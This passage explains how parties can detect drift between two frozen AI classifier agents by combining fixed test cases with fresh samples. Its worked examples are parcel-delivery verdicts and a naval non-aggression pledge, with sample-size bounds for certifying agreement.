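Recertification shows that the agents disagree now, but not why. Fixed cases can show which agent has changed, but can't reveal a disagreement about a kind of case that the set doesn't contain. If the parties do both, the combination narrows down the cause:

| | The agents agree on fresh cases | The agents disagree on fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on fixed cases are unchanged | No sign of drift in the judges | The mix has shifted or a new kind of case has appeared |
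| Verdicts on fixed cases have changed | Both agents have changed in the same way, or one has changed only on cases that are now rare | At least one agent has changed, and the mix may have shifted too |

For example, the two frozen agents disagree on 0.5% of parcels handed to a person and 40% of unattended ones. At the 5% threshold, "delivered" passes with up to eight contradictions in 300 comparisons. A random sample of 300 would contain about four contradictions at signing, when 2% of parcels were unattended, and about 37 once that share reaches 30%. Recertification would then remove "delivered" from the list, even though the agents still disagree on only 0.5% of parcels handed to a person.

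Both agents would classify the old parcels in the fixed set exactly as before, so the parties could stop looking for a faulty update and test parcels delivered to a person separately from those delivered unattended. Only the unattended parcels would fail, so the parties would know which rule to write. After writing it, they could add unattended parcels with agreed verdicts to the fixed set.

If the fixed set dates from before the first drone delivery, only fresh cases can reveal a disagreement about flight logs, and they will once drones carry a noticeable share of parcels. In joint drift, where the agents change in the same way, they agree on every fresh case, so only fixed cases of the affected kind reveal the change.

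Neither method detects careless couriers if both agents keep accepting photos as before. The human labels on Li's reference cases don't help either, because they record only whether the old parcels arrived. The parties still have to phone some buyers to check whether newer parcels arrived.

For the non-aggression pledge, a threshold of 5% is much too loose, since a single disputed incident may release one side from its promise. To certify "hostile act" at 0.5%, the agents would need 539 comparisons without a contradiction under the Wilson bound, or 598 under the exact bound. Two navies are unlikely to have that many shared records of serious incidents. They would have to invent most of the test cases, and agreement on invented incidents does little to guarantee agreement on real encounters that look different.
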